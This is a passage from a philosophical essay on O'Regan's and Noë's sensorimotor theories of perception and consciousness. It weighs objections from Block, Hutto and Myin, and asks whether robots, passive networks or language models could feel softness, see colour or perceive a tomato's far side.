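Yellow matches exactly, and red and green are each off by one chip. Philipona and O'Regan say that blue is also within one chip, but Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, point out that it is off by two chips in both hue and lightness. Four random guesses among 320 coloured chips would probably do much worse, but, as Johnson and Wright complain, the study doesn't compare the two charts statistically. They add that only 38 of the 110 languages have a basic word for each of the four colours, which is a problem if these colours are supposed to be especially worth naming.

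Johnson and Wright also think the measure is faulty. They compare surfaces with factors (0.4, 0.22, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (1, 1, 0.4). The first has the smallest factor and so comes closest to losing a dimension, but the measure ranks the third as most singular. This objection seems less serious given that the measure compares a surface's factors with one another, so a darker version of the same red gets the same score. If we went by the smallest factor alone, a very dark grey would count as highly singular. Later versions of the theory use a simpler measure based on closeness to zero.

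A more basic worry is that each surface has its own three patterns. A suitable choice of coordinates can make any list of numbers look simple, and Johnson and Wright compare this to a baker who claims to make a cake from one ingredient, a mixture of flour, butter, sugar, egg, milk and baking powder. Philipona and O'Regan had a reason to choose their patterns, which are the ones the surface dims without mixing, but it is less clear whether the patterns mean anything to a perceiver. Johnson and Wright claim only that the conclusions need more support, not that they are false. Philipona and O'Regan (2008), in *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, dispute the difficulties.

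Even a perfect fit would explain only why four colours stand out, not why red looks the way it does rather than the way green does. O'Regan concedes that he is "still far from characterizing redness completely". The matrix is also a law about surfaces and receptors, in which movement has no special role. *v* changes in the same way when a cloud covers the sun as when someone carries the paper into shade. The law becomes a sensorimotor contingency only for a perceiver who can move the paper or herself.

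If O'Regan is right, a machine's colours depend on its sensors. The same paper would have a different matrix for a camera whose filters differ from human receptors, and different surfaces might be singular for that camera. A passive network could receive photographs of red things in every kind of light, but it could never move a red thing and observe the result.

### Why touching differs from thinking

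The law of softness does not explain why pressing a sponge feels so different from thinking about pressing one. O'Regan attributes the difference to three properties of sensory interactions:

- **Bodiliness:** moving the body immediately changes sensory input.
- **Insubordinateness:** the outside world can also change sensory input without the perceiver's control. An insect inside the sponge might brush her fingers while she keeps them still.
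- **Grabbiness:** a sudden change in sensory input automatically captures attention. If the sponge hides a pin, the prick interrupts whatever she was thinking about.

O'Regan says that thoughts, memories and the body's automatic internal processes mostly lack these properties. A person can drop or change a thought at will, and turning her head doesn't affect it. A sensation is only partly under her control, and O'Regan thinks this is what people mean when they say that it seems real or present. The 2011 book included a fourth property, richness, meaning that there is always more of the world to explore. Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian Credentials?*, notes that O'Regan later dropped it because unconscious experience can also be rich.

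Sensory presence requires that a machine control some of the changes in its inputs but not all of them. Bodiliness requires that the machine's outputs change its inputs at once, which a passive network's outputs don't do. Insubordinateness requires that some inputs change for reasons the machine doesn't control. A passive network easily meets this requirement because it controls none of its inputs, but a program that only ever looked at its own drawing on an otherwise blank screen would not.

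To have grabbiness, a machine must organize its processing so that a sudden change can interrupt what it is doing. This requires an ongoing task to interrupt. A classifier that processes one photograph at a time has no other task for a bright flash to interrupt. The mechanism called "attention" in a language model gives some parts of the input more weight than others, but this does not by itself amount to grabbiness.

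These three properties are not hard to build into a machine. A robot vacuum cleaner changes its input by moving, meets chairs that someone else has moved, and abandons its route when its bumper hits one. It arguably has all three properties, unless planning a route is too simple to count as the "cognitive processing" that O'Regan says a sudden change must interrupt. Paine thinks grabbiness also involves at least a minimal desire, because a creature whose attention goes to sudden noises must care about what is out there. O'Regan's definition does not require this, since he describes grabbiness as a matter of how sensory systems are wired.

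The three properties are objective facts about an interaction, and a system can have them without being conscious of anything. In O'Regan's account, they contribute to a conscious feeling of reality because the perceiver could notice them if she attended to them, and because grabbiness gives the world some actual control over her thoughts.

### The dishwashing robot

In his 2014 chapter, O'Regan discusses consciousness using the example of someone washing the dishes while absorbed in a television programme. She wipes the plate with the sponge rather than the sponge with the plate, so the sponge's softness plays a part in her rational behaviour. Yet people would not normally say she is conscious of the softness.

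A dishwashing robot could do the same. It might detect that sponges are soft and dishes are hard, and use this to choose what to wipe with. O'Regan grants that the robot would be exercising mastery of softness and using it in its behaviour, but he thinks nobody would call the robot conscious of the softness. Printing "Currently checking softness to choose between sponge and plate" would not change this, because the robot's dishwashing routine could produce that line automatically.

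To seem conscious, the robot would have to show that it knew what it was doing in a wider context. While using the softness, it would have to be able to turn its attention to other things, such as the heat of the water, the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It might also notice that there are more dishes than usual today, or think that reading a book would be more pleasant. It need not be thinking of any of these, but it would have to know that it could. O'Regan describes them as latent facts on the fringe of awareness. *Higher-order cognitive access* to a quality is his term for using it while being able to attend in this way to other facts about oneself and the situation.

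He takes the idea from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious if its owner has a thought about being in that state. He objects that people, rather than their mental states, are conscious. He also objects that a thought about a state seems to leave out the feel, since someone can be conscious of the *fact* that a sponge is soft after reading about it in a book. O'Regan thinks the latent facts supply what is missing. The person at the sink could notice that she is using her right hand, that the sponge changes under her fingers as they move, and that something might prick her at any moment. He claims that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than potential conscious access to all such facts.

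In the earlier *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010), O'Regan also says that a machine needs a self. An agent is conscious of a feel, on his account, if it has a notion of self and this self has access to the fact that it is exercising the relevant contingencies. He regards both the self and the access as computational processes that robotics could in principle supply.

O'Regan does not say how to test for higher-order access, but his objection to the printed line suggests a way. Someone could turn up the television, leave a book on the counter or ask an unexpected question, and then see whether the robot used the new fact. A robot that complained of tired limbs but never rested or slowed down might only be reciting. Language models now write such remarks fluently, so words alone are weaker evidence than they were when O'Regan wrote the chapter.

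He also leaves open how many latent facts are enough. A robot that could turn from softness to the water's temperature would still be within its dishwashing routine, but a robot that could turn to anything in a person's life would probably satisfy him. He suggests that higher and lower forms of access may be the ends of a continuum, so machines in between might be conscious to some degree.

### Could there be feel without thought?

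Hutto, who wanted to remove mastery from the 2001 theory, also wants to remove access from O'Regan's. As O'Regan reports their view, Hutto and Erik Myin regard access as a surrender to theories that explain the mind by representations in the head, and would keep only the sensorimotor contingencies. This is a disagreement between allies, since O'Regan credits Myin with the sponge example.

O'Regan's critics object partly to the idea that higher-order access involves representations. He is willing to give up that idea if access turns out to be a skilful activity that involves none. He insists only that washing dishes absent-mindedly differs from attending to the sponge. His account therefore does not require a machine to store what it knows in a particular format.

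O'Regan doesn't accept that sensorimotor interaction alone is enough for feel. Some philosophers believe in a basic "organismic" feel that needs no developed mind, because a person who chats while washing up still seems to feel the sponge in some way, and newborn babies and frogs presumably feel things even if they can't reflect on them. O'Regan replies that the digestive system, the immune system, plants, thermostats and guided missiles also interact with their surroundings in lawful ways, but "surely they do not feel anything."

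O'Regan questions why the ability to learn, or any amount of complexity, should give a system feel. On that view, the worm *C. elegans*, with its fixed number of cells and set nerve pathways, might feel nothing, while a fly, a frog or a mouse feels because it can learn. One could define feel as a certain degree of flexibility and complexity, but then economies and biological evolution might qualify.

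O'Regan thinks emotion does not explain feel either. If a brain system for drives or arousal produced feel as a by-product, someone would still have to explain why its activity feels like anything, and the same goes for synchronized nerve cells or quantum effects. Paine argues that the self in O'Regan's account needs emotion. Her point could still hold if emotion is part of having a self rather than a substance that creates feel, but O'Regan does not make emotion a condition.

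O'Regan's argument against organismic feel relies on the intuition that thermostats and plants feel nothing. Someone who bases feel on life can agree about thermostats and missiles without accepting his conclusion, though she would still have to account for plants, which are alive. His question about complexity also applies to his own account, since we can ask why being able to think about the television should put feel into a system that lacked it. O'Regan would answer that access does not create feel and that "conscious" means having this kind of access to a quality. He defends that definition by appealing to what people normally say. But people also normally say that babies and frogs feel pain, so ordinary usage does not clearly favour him.

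O'Regan accepts that if consciousness requires higher-order access, babies and animals have less of it than human adults and do not consciously experience pain in the same way, "if at all". He finds this uncomfortable, and concludes that consciousness is a poor criterion for animal rights or for deciding whether babies should have anaesthetics, and that such practices need some other justification. His account also implies, though he does not say so in the chapter, that a sufficiently thoughtful robot could be more conscious than a newborn child. Readers who are more certain that babies feel pain than they are of any definition of consciousness have a strong reason to reject the account.

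### The comparison with life

O'Regan often compares his approach to the end of vitalism, the belief that a special force makes living things alive. Biologists did not find one. They came to treat life as an abstract description of what organisms do, and divided the problem into smaller ones that physics and chemistry could handle. O'Regan thinks people who look for the brain process that generates feel are repeating the vitalists' mistake. Verschure's *Kevin O'Regan on consciousness and qualia* summarizes a related argument, that if scientists found the exact neurons responsible for redness, they could still ask why those neurons produce red and not green.

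Block prefers a comparison with water. Water falls from the sky and comes out of taps, but these facts do not make it water, since another substance could do the same. All samples of water are H₂O, and he expects experiences of red to share something equally deep, probably in the brain. O'Regan answers that experience is not a thing but is more like life, force or being a predator, which depend on how something behaves rather than what it is made of. We can imagine living things made of quite different materials, for example.

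This disagreement matters a great deal for machines. If feel is like water, a robot could behave exactly as a feeling creature does and still lack the essential ingredient. If it is like life as O'Regan understands life, there is no further ingredient for the robot to lack. The analogy does not settle which is right. Once biologists had explained growth, reproduction and metabolism, there was little left for a vital force to explain. Critics of O'Regan think that something *is* left after an account of interaction and access, and he needs a separate argument to show that they are mistaken. (Noë also connects mind with life, but he draws the opposite conclusion about machines.)

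O'Regan thinks people resist his view because they feel threatened by the thought that feel might be only a way of interacting, as people early in the twentieth century felt threatened by the thought that life might be only a chemical process. He says they unconsciously keep the concept of consciousness vague to avoid sharing it with machines. He includes roboticists and artificial intelligence researchers in this charge, and calls their belief that something is missing "a form of anthropocentric chauvinism". He may be right about the psychology, but that wouldn't show that the belief is false. Block's objections mostly concern dreams, images and the brain, and they would be just as strong if the question of machine consciousness had never come up.

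### From theoretical possibility to prediction

O'Regan has become more optimistic about conscious machines. In *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (O'Regan, 2007), he concluded that building raw feel into a robot was possible in theory but a long way off. In *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels* (O'Regan, 2012), he argued that the sensorimotor approach accounts for feel, and that the remaining problems are access and the self. He thought these would be very difficult to build, but not logically impossible.

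In May 2021, O'Regan spoke at IDSIA, a Swiss institute for artificial intelligence research. The announcement, *Talk on Why machines will soon have phenomenal consciousness*, includes his claim that nothing stands in the way of machines becoming conscious "very soon, i.e. in the next decades". He argues there that the supposed obstacle disappears once people think clearly about what they mean by experience. This argument would remove an objection in principle, but it would not show that engineers can build a self and higher-order access into machines within decades.

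The talk took place about eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and O'Regan does not appear to have published an assessment of language models since. He says in his 2010 comments that thinking requires no action, just as computers process symbols without moving. On this account, a model that has learned from text that sponges are soft could perhaps think about softness, but only as someone who has read about it and never felt it. Better reasoning might bring such a model closer to higher-order access without giving it the sensory quality of softness.

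### Block's demand for a law of red

If the quality of an experience is a set of laws, O'Regan should be able to say which ones, and Block presses him on this throughout O'Regan and Block. Block cites an experiment in which Goodale and Murphy had people reach for blocks at angles from 5 to 70 degrees away from their line of sight. Their grip was about equally accurate throughout this range, although conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees than at 5. Some of the laws that govern reaching therefore seem not to be part of how things look, and Block doubts that O'Regan can exclude them without first asking which experiences are conscious.

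O'Regan replies that every law the brain is tuned to and that affects behaviour belongs to the quality of the experience. Being able to grip things accurately at the edge of vision, or to step over a kerb without looking down, is part of what seeing at the edge is like. A robot's engineers could apply this criterion without asking the robot anything, since they need only find out which laws affect its behaviour. Oddly, the criterion also implies that people may be quite wrong about what their own vision is like, because they don't notice many of the laws that affect their behaviour.

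O'Regan also has a good answer to Block's argument about afterimages. When someone stares at a red rectangle and then looks at white paper, they see a green rectangle, which seems to grow as they move the paper away, whereas a real object would seem to shrink. Block takes this to show that similar experiences can obey different laws. O'Regan points out that some laws of ordinary seeing hold for the afterimage and others fail, so it looks as one would expect, like a coloured surface that behaves strangely.

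Dreams are harder for the theory to explain. A sleeper's eyes receive no light from the red thing in her dream, and nothing she does changes it in a regular way. Block repeatedly asks O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law common to seeing, imagining and dreaming of red, but O'Regan never does. He says that in a vivid dream the brain is in a state like the one it is in when tuned to the laws of red, and so registers these laws as applying when they do not. Block calls this a capitulation, because the three cases now share a brain state instead of a sensorimotor law.

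O'Regan denies it, arguing that the state matters only because of the laws it is tuned to. Without them, nothing would make it a state of experiencing red instead of green. This position is coherent but weaker than the claim that the quality *is* the interaction. On this view, the interaction explains which experience a brain state supports, but the experience can occur when no interaction is taking place.

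Block also denies that any of this closes the explanatory gap, the difficulty of seeing why a physical process should come with a particular experience. He finds it no clearer why being tuned to a law should feel like red than why a brain state should. He argues that adding cognitive access does not help, because a machine or an alien might represent all the laws of human vision in a way that involves no experience. O'Regan answers that representing a law differs from being tuned to it. A Martian could study the laws of human vision, but its brain could not be tuned to them while its sense organs and limbs followed other laws. If a device gave the Martian sensorimotor contingencies close to those of humans, it might begin to have experiences like ours.

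O'Regan responds to the explanatory gap by arguing that descriptions of interaction are closer to descriptions of experience than descriptions of neurons are. "It squishes when I press it" does tell us something about what softness is like, but he has no comparable description for red. He also says that his account of the sponge is "a matter of definition, not a matter of fact". If so, a robot that met all his conditions would feel softness by definition, and anyone who still wondered whether it felt anything would have to be using "feel" in another sense. Block plainly is, and a definition can't show that his question is empty.

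### Does the body have to be physical?

Under O'Regan's conditions, a machine must be tuned to the laws that link movement and sensation, including the three that give sensations their presence. It must also have a notion of itself and be able to attend to the sensory quality as one of many facts it could take up. It does not need life, emotion or any particular material. The remaining question is whether the movements must be those of a physical body.

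As in the 2001 theory, the movements need not be taking place at the time. Arrabales and O'Regan discuss patients who show signs of thought in brain scans but cannot move. O'Regan adds that such a patient need only assume that the effects of movement he learned earlier in life are still available, even if he is wrong.

Block takes the argument further by imagining a brain in a vat with exactly the same activity as the brain of someone looking at red. It has no body, and perhaps never had one. O'Regan agrees that it would experience red, provided that the vat creates a perfect illusion of a physical environment and that the brain has fully encoded a past that includes seeing red things. He calls this a pathological case, but if he is right about it, a physical body is not strictly necessary for experiencing red.

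O'Regan does not apply this to simulated robots, but it is hard to see how he could treat them differently from physical ones. A virtual sponge can yield to virtual fingers, and virtual objects can move unexpectedly and interrupt what the robot is doing. A controller that has learned the laws governing these interactions is tuned to them in the same sense as a controller with real motors. Bodiliness in O'Regan's sense therefore seems to require only a reliable difference between the changes in input that a machine's own movements cause and those that happen anyway, and a good simulation can provide that.

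The concession may also weaken O'Regan's case against passive networks. An ordinary image classifier still fails, because nothing in its training tuned it to the effects of movement. But engineers could train a network on recordings of a robot's movements and the sensory changes that followed. The network might then encode the same laws as the robot without ever having moved anything. O'Regan says that the laws must have been "previously learned", but since he accepts a brain that has merely encoded a past, the network may not have to learn them by acting.

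## Noë: perception as bodily understanding

For O'Regan, thought makes a person conscious of a quality that her sensorimotor skills already give her. In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë makes a kind of understanding part of perception itself, since he holds that to perceive is to have sensations that one understands. Like mastery in the 2001 theory, this understanding is a practical skill that people usually can't put into words.

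This bodily know-how is *sensorimotor understanding*, and Noë claims that it gives experience its content, meaning what the experience presents the world as being like. He also claims that perception depends on this know-how constitutively, which means that the know-how is part of perceiving and does more than help to bring it about. In Noë's contrasting example, a boxer's left hook depends on his training only instrumentally, because the punch would be just as effective if he had learned it some other way.

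### What understanding adds to being tuned

A missile is tuned to the laws of tracking if it corrects its course properly. Noë thinks perception requires more than this. In his example, a listener who knows German may hear "Nein" as the word for "no", while an English speaker in another context may hear the same sound as the number nine. What each listener hears depends on what she knows. The two will also be disposed to react differently, but Noë thinks it is a mistake to equate their experiences with those dispositions.

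The example shows that knowledge can shape the experience of someone who already has experiences, but it helps less in recognizing such knowledge in a machine. Noë's remarks on DF, a patient who can grasp objects she cannot describe, are more useful. He says that using visual information to guide movement is not enough to show that someone has normal sensorimotor skills. The person must also understand how movement affects sensation.

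Noë mentions a water beetle whose swimming changes directly in response to light. Normally this takes the beetle up to the air it needs, but if the light comes from below, it swims to the bottom and dies. Noë uses the beetle only to suggest how vision may have begun, but it also illustrates the difference between reacting to light and being ready for how the light will change when one turns. Nothing in the example suggests that the beetle is ready in this way. Much the same may be true of a missile with a simple steering circuit.

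Understanding also connects sensation with many kinds of movement and thought. People turn towards a sharp sound, duck when a ball comes at them and look at whoever is speaking. Noë doesn't say how much of this understanding a perceiver needs. He accepts that flies can see, though only within the limits of what they understand, so the minimum can't be very high.

### Sensation without sight

Noë's main evidence that perception needs understanding is *experiential blindness*, a failure to see despite something like normal visual sensation. It would result from an inability to connect stimulation with movement and thought, rather than from damage to the eyes or brain, which causes ordinary blindness.

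Some people who had been blind since birth still could not see normally just after surgeons removed their cataracts, which suggests that sight requires more than light reaching a working eye. Oliver Sacks's patient Virgil reported a meaningless blur of light, movement and colour, and realized that the blur was his surgeon's face only when the surgeon spoke. Another patient, S.B., still did not look around a room a month after his operation, and ignored visible objects unless someone pointed them out. Noë compares such visual impressions to hearing a foreign language.

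He admits that these cases are inconclusive. Years without clear images may have stunted the patients' neural connections, so their sensations may have been abnormal too.

Distorting lenses avoid this problem, because the wearer's visual system has developed normally and the light that reaches it is sharp. In an experiment by Ivo Kohler, a man known as K wore prism spectacles. Whenever he moved his head, walls seemed to slant, roads to arch and the truck he was following to bend. Noë describes this as failing to see rather than seeing differently. That seems too strong, since K could tell that he was looking at a truck, and Noë himself calls the blindness partial. One could equally say that K saw familiar things behaving strangely, which fits Hutto's earlier point that people whose expectations fail are usually surprised, not blind.

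K's experience after he adapted to the spectacles and then took them off is better evidence. Light now reached his eyes as it had for most of his life, but the room seemed to move when he walked, and he missed objects when he reached for them. The same kind of stimulation had supported normal sight before the experiment, so the difference must be due to what he had learned.

When people first wear lenses that invert the scene, the world appears to lurch whenever they move their heads. Myin and Degenaar point out in *Enactive Vision* that it should look inverted but stable if experience depended on stimulation alone. When experimenters use a chin rest to keep the head still, wearers adapt very little, and the adaptation that does occur seems to affect how they feel their bodies more than what they see. Researchers disagree about whether vision ever fully rights itself, even in people who move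 freely. These experiments strongly suggest that the spatial side of vision depends on a learned relation between movement and stimulation, but they don't show that someone without such learning would have no visual experience at all.

### The far side of the tomato

A tomato on a table reflects light to the eyes only from its near side, but it looks like a whole tomato. The back seems to be there in a way that a mere guess about it would not explain. Noë calls this the problem of perceptual presence.

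Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, argues that presence cannot be explained by supposing that the brain fills in the missing part with an inner picture. People make pictures to display things, and a picture works only for someone to whom things can already be present.

Noë explains perceptual presence by access. The back of the tomato is present to the perceiver as available because she knows how to bring it into view, by leaning over or turning the tomato round. She does not need a picture of it in her head. Noë gives the same account of the unfocused detail in a scene and of a car's colour when nobody is attending to it. O'Regan explains the felt reality of a sensation by features of the current interaction, such as its power to grab attention, whereas Noë emphasizes what the perceiver could do next.

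But access can seem too weak a requirement for seeing. Someone may know exactly how to bring the contents of a closed cupboard into view without seeing them. In 2021, Noë partly accepts that access extends this far. He says that seeing a tomato involves a sense of the space behind one's head and beyond the walls of the room, and that things are always more or less within reach. He also treats each sense as a different style of access, and thought as another. The contents of the cupboard might then be present mainly to thought. This is a sensible reply, but it makes presence a matter of degree, and Noë does not say how much access seeing requires.

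Noë extends his account of the senses as skills for reaching things to concepts. In the précis, he suggests that sensorimotor skills may deserve to count as primitive conceptual skills, with no sharp line between the two. By 2021, he calls concepts skills of access. For example, a person sees the tomato as edible and as something with a price. When a person and a monkey look at a book, their visual systems may respond in similar ways, but only the person sees it as a book, because books have a role in human life.

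This gives thought a different role from the one it had in 2001, when it made someone aware of what she was already using her visual skills to do. In the précis, Noë says that a creature incapable of thought could never see. He still counts animals as perceivers because he treats their practical skills as an early form of thought, which requires no language. It would follow that engineers could not turn a camera into a perceiver just by attaching a language model to it. The model's concept of a tomato would have to help the system reach for, turn or find one.

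### Must a perceiver move?

Noë says that perceiving is something we do, and he claims that it depends on knowing how movement affects stimulation. Two cases seem to count against him. People can lie back and watch the clouds, and patients with optic ataxia can report how an object is oriented even though they can't adjust their hands to grasp it. Noë answers that he does not claim that perception is for guiding action. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, reads him in the same way and says that the know-how matters more than the activity itself.

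The 2001 answer about paralysed people is that they still know what movement would do, which by itself would cover someone who could no longer move at all. Noë adds that paralysed people can usually move their eyes and head, and can move through their surroundings in a wheelchair.

Yet Noë is reluctant to go that far. He argues that complete paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness, because an image that stays on the same part of the retina fades. He attributes this to sensory fatigue, so it has little bearing on an ordinary camera, which keeps recording an unchanging scene. He also imagines a person who is deaf and blind, has no sense of her own posture and cannot act with her body, although her skin still works. Noë thinks that if someone pressed a warm spoon against her thigh, she might feel warmth without perceiving a warm object, and might not even feel that the warmth was on her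 thigh. She also could not discover that an object was rectangular, because there is no single sensation of a rectangle and she could not run her hands along its edges.

This is persuasive for someone who has never moved, but the person in Noë's example has *lost* the ability to move. If a paralysed person keeps her know-how, Noë needs to explain why this person doesn't. Perhaps she still has it but can't apply it, because her sensations no longer relate to movement in any familiar way. Noë says that a perceiver must "possess and make use of" sensorimotor knowledge.

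According to these texts, a perceiver must therefore be using her know-how, but she need not be moving at the time. Movement matters mainly for learning. Noë says the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment developed abnormal depth perception because an animal can test the effects of movement only by moving itself. He adds in a note that this kitten wasn't blind and probably knew a good deal about the effects of moving its eyes and head.

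Noë argues that if perception consists partly in bodily skills, and only a creature with a suitable body could have those skills, then to perceive like us "you must have a body like ours." He also expects the instructions for seeing to refer to the body. To pick up a cup, for example, a perceiver could fix her gaze on it and follow a rule such as "reach where I'm looking" instead of working out its coordinates. That rule would be meaningless in a machine without eyes and hands.

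For Noë, as in the 2001 reply to the charge of chauvinism, a body like ours need not be identical to ours. He adds that the vibrating device for blind people falls short of ordinary vision because its few vibrators support only crude patterns of dependence between movement and stimulation, whereas a retina supports very fine ones. By this standard, a robot with a good camera on a mobile neck could come closer to human vision than the device does, even without being made of flesh.

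### Could a brain do it alone?

Ned Block thinks that Noë has mistaken a cause of experience for a part of it. Thompson and Cosmelli explain in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011) that, for Block, the right brain state would be enough for the experience to occur, even in a brain that had formed by chance from drifting particles. O'Regan was willing to grant experience to a brain in a vat that had encoded a suitable past, but Noë resists this. He holds in the 2004 book that the active life of a skilful animal realizes experience, and he says in Edge's *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World* that consciousness "doesn't happen in the brain alone."

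Clark replies that Noë's evidence does not support this, because when blind users of the vibrating device move the camera, the movement may only train the brain, which could then produce the experience by itself. Clark seems to be right, and the same reply works for K and his spectacles. Noë's treatment of paralysis makes his position harder to defend, because if know-how survives without movement, the brain is the obvious place for it.

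Dreams are as much a problem for Noë's theory as for O'Regan's. Noë has answered that dreams lack the detail and stability of perception, but his opponents reply that some dreams have both.

Thompson and Cosmelli defend Noë by arguing that he is explaining what it is for a whole person to perceive, and that Block misreads him as making a metaphysical claim about the smallest physical basis of experience. They also argue that a vat that kept a brain working would have to adjust the blood supply to the brain's activity from moment to moment, and that the brain would have to regulate the vat in turn. They conclude that such a vat would be a substitute body.

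This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could keep a human brain working normally without something like a body. It does not refute Block, who can treat the substitute body as one more cause. It also has little bearing on artificial neural networks, because their hardware needs electricity and cooling but nothing like this constant mutual regulation.

### A network that has learned about viewpoint

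Noë does not apply these conditions to a network trained on recordings, so the following is an inference from his view. Suppose engineers train a network on videos of household objects until, given one photograph of a tomato, it can generate the view from behind.

The network has learned how appearance varies with viewpoint, the same regularity a person relies on when walking round the table. It has probably not learned this as a set of sentences, which fits Noë's description of the knowledge as implicit. If the recordings also include the camera's movements, the network might correctly predict the result of any movement described to it. It could then meet the part of Noë's condition that requires familiarity with how stimulation varies.

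But the perceiver knows the effects of *her own* movements, and the network has no movements of its own. It also produces a picture of the back of the tomato, which Noë thinks perceivers don't need to do, and it has no way of getting to the back. Noë says in a note that being able to state the patterns of dependence would not in itself be evidence of the relevant perceptual capacities. Generating correct images seems comparable, since the network correctly answers a question about movement without being able to move.

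Calling the network experientially blind would be misleading. Virgil had rich visual sensations but could not tell that he was looking at a face. An image classifier can label the face immediately, but that is no reason to think it has sensations. The comparison supports Noë's claim that sensation is not enough for sight, and it suggests that correct labels might not be enough either.

Suppose the engineers install the network in a robot, and it successfully steers a camera round the tomato on its first attempt. If Noë's remark about the kitten applied to every possible perceiver, the robot would still lack know-how, because the network had not learned by moving itself. But Noë was explaining how an animal learns, and he describes know-how without mentioning where it came from. It is more natural to conclude that the network became part of a system with a bodily skill when it gained a body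 it could control. On this reading, the original network is excluded by design.

### Does seeing need understanding at all?

Hutto and Erik Myin argue in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism* that basic perception has no content, meaning that it does not represent the world in a way that could be true or false. In their view, evolution and individual history shape how animals respond to their surroundings, and thought with content develops only with language and other shared practices.

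Myin and Degenaar apply this approach to vision. They argue that if knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies comes between stimulation and seeing, it looks like an inner representation of those contingencies, which sensorimotor theory was supposed to do without. They replace this knowledge with *attunement*, a sensitivity to how stimuli change with movement that an organism acquires through a history of interactions. These interactions change the organism without leaving a description of the contingencies inside it, just as a bird's wings suit the air without representing it. To see the tomato as solid, a perceiver only has to be attuned to how its appearance would change with movement.

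In his 2021 reply, Noë insists that perception depends on knowledge of the contingencies, not merely on the fact that they hold. He thinks that without knowledge, the theory would reduce mind to something that is not mind. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a non sequitur. Even if nothing in an animal's brain represents a sunset, it doesn't follow that the animal's experience is not *of* a sunset. That would follow only if whatever an animal experiences had to be represented inside its head, an assumption that enactivists are supposed to reject. Noë also objects to their description of organisms as "set up to be set off" by their surroundings, which he thinks turns an animal into a robot and leaves out anything the animal itself does.

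The point about the sunset is good, but the two sides are closer than Noë suggests. Hutto and Myin say that basic perception is directed at the world, and Noë considers whether he has misread them before deciding that he hasn't. He now recommends avoiding the word "content", which he used freely in 2004, and he says that the knowledge he means is neither linguistic nor propositional. Attunement is more than the fact that contingencies hold, because it is a lasting change in the organism. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such a change is enough to make things present to a perceiver.

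A robot that had learned to see by moving around would at least have the kind of history Myin and Degenaar ask for, while a network trained only on recordings would not. Noë would ask whether anything was present to the robot. He also denies that explaining how a robot works shows how an animal's mind works.

### Robots with bodies

The 2004 account requires a suitable body, know-how about the effects of moving it, and some connection between that know-how and thought, but it does not require life. Noë usually writes about "animals" and "creatures", but he argues that perception needs a body because of the skills a body makes possible. In a note to the précis, he says his view may rule out the idea that a suitably programmed computer could have an intelligence like ours, "if not in principle, then certainly in practice". He leaves the topic for another occasion. The note is about a program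 that could run on any hardware, which is a different case from a robot with its own sensors and limbs.

In 2021, Noë adds that things can be present only to a being that has a world, and that having a world requires caring and having a stake in how things are. He says animals have worlds but is not persuaded that machines do, and he mentions AlphaGo, Watson, GPT-3 and Rodney Brooks's robots. The first three lack bodies to explore with, so they would already fail the 2004 conditions. Brooks's robots move around and use their sensors, so they are a better test of whether caring is a further requirement.

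Noë's doubts about these machines do not amount to an argument against all possible machines. His claim that mind requires life would supply one, but the 2004 account does not include that claim. A robot might find its way to the far side of a tomato and know that tomatoes are food, without caring whether it got there. The 2004 conditions do not settle whether this indifference would stop it from seeing the tomato, or whether a machine could come to care.

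## Noë's claim that mind requires life

In his later work, Noë connects mind with life, which suggests that a robot that cared about nothing could not see. Noë (2009) argues in *Out of our heads* that the science of mind must give priority to "the whole, living being".

In this book Noë uses "consciousness" broadly, for thinking, feeling and the way a world "shows up" in perception, so his claims about it apply to seeing too. He still denies that a brain could be conscious on its own. He says computers can't think for largely the same reason brains can't, which is that meaningful thought arises only for a whole animal engaged with its environment.

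That reason clearly applies to a computer on a desk. Its implications are less clear for a robot with cameras and wheels, which is also a whole thing engaged with its environment, though not an animal. In his opening chapter, Noë asks whether a patient in a vegetative state is like a robot, by which he means something that reacts to stimulation without feeling anything. He is assuming that robots don't feel, and to argue for this he needs to explain what being alive contributes.

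### From recognizing an organism to granting it a mind

Noë starts with how we know that other people have minds. He thinks our confidence is practical, whereas philosophers often treat it as an inference from what we observe people say and do. In his view, we can't seriously doubt that our friends have minds, because the doubt would require a detachment that is incompatible with the life we share with them. Science normally requires detachment, so it seems unable to study mind, but Noë believes we can be rigorously empirical without treating living things as mere mechanisms.

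Biology is his model for this, and the argument has five steps:

1. Someone who takes a purely detached, mechanistic attitude towards a thing cannot find a mind in it.
2. Biology requires a different attitude. To recognize an organism is to see it as a unity, a whole that acts, and not just as a place where chemical processes happen.
3. To see a thing as a unity of this kind is to see it as having interests, so that events can be good or bad for it.
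4. A being that acts on its own interests has at least a primitive mind.
5. So anyone who recognizes an organism has already granted it a primitive mind.

When a bacterium swims towards sugar, a chemist could describe every reaction involved without mentioning food. A biologist will say that the bacterium is swimming towards food, and something counts as food only in relation to a creature that needs it.

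If the argument works, it shows that everything alive has at least a primitive mind. Noë's claim that everything with a mind is alive does not follow from this. To reach it, he would have to add that a mind must have interests of its own and that only living things have such interests. The way biologists look at organisms doesn't support this addition, since someone can learn to see a bacterium as a creature with needs without learning anything about robots.

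People can also see a mind where there isn't one. Noë discusses the comedy *The Man with Two Brains*, in which a surgeon falls in love with a brain in a jar and gives it a hat, a scarf and red wax lips. Noë takes this to show how hard it is even to conceive of a consciousness without a face. But the scene also suggests that people readily adopt an engaged attitude towards an object once it has something like a face. A robot manufacturer could easily give its robots faces.

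A defender could reply that biologists have better grounds than the surgeon, because a bacterium's needs help to explain where it swims, whereas a hat explains nothing about a brain. This is a good reply, but it makes the case depend on what explains the bacterium's behaviour, not on anyone's attitude. If a robot's needs best explained what it did, the robot would have a similar claim to a mind.

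The primitive mind in this argument must also be much less than consciousness in Noë's usual sense. He describes a Belgian woman who couldn't open her eyes because a stroke had damaged a nerve. Her doctors thought she was in a vegetative state, partly because she did not blink or follow moving objects, but she had overheard the discussions about whether to keep her alive. Noë contrasts her with patients who really are in a vegetative state, and says we don't know whether they feel pain or hear a door slam. Those patients are undoubtedly alive, so if being alive were enough for hearing, we would know that they hear the door.

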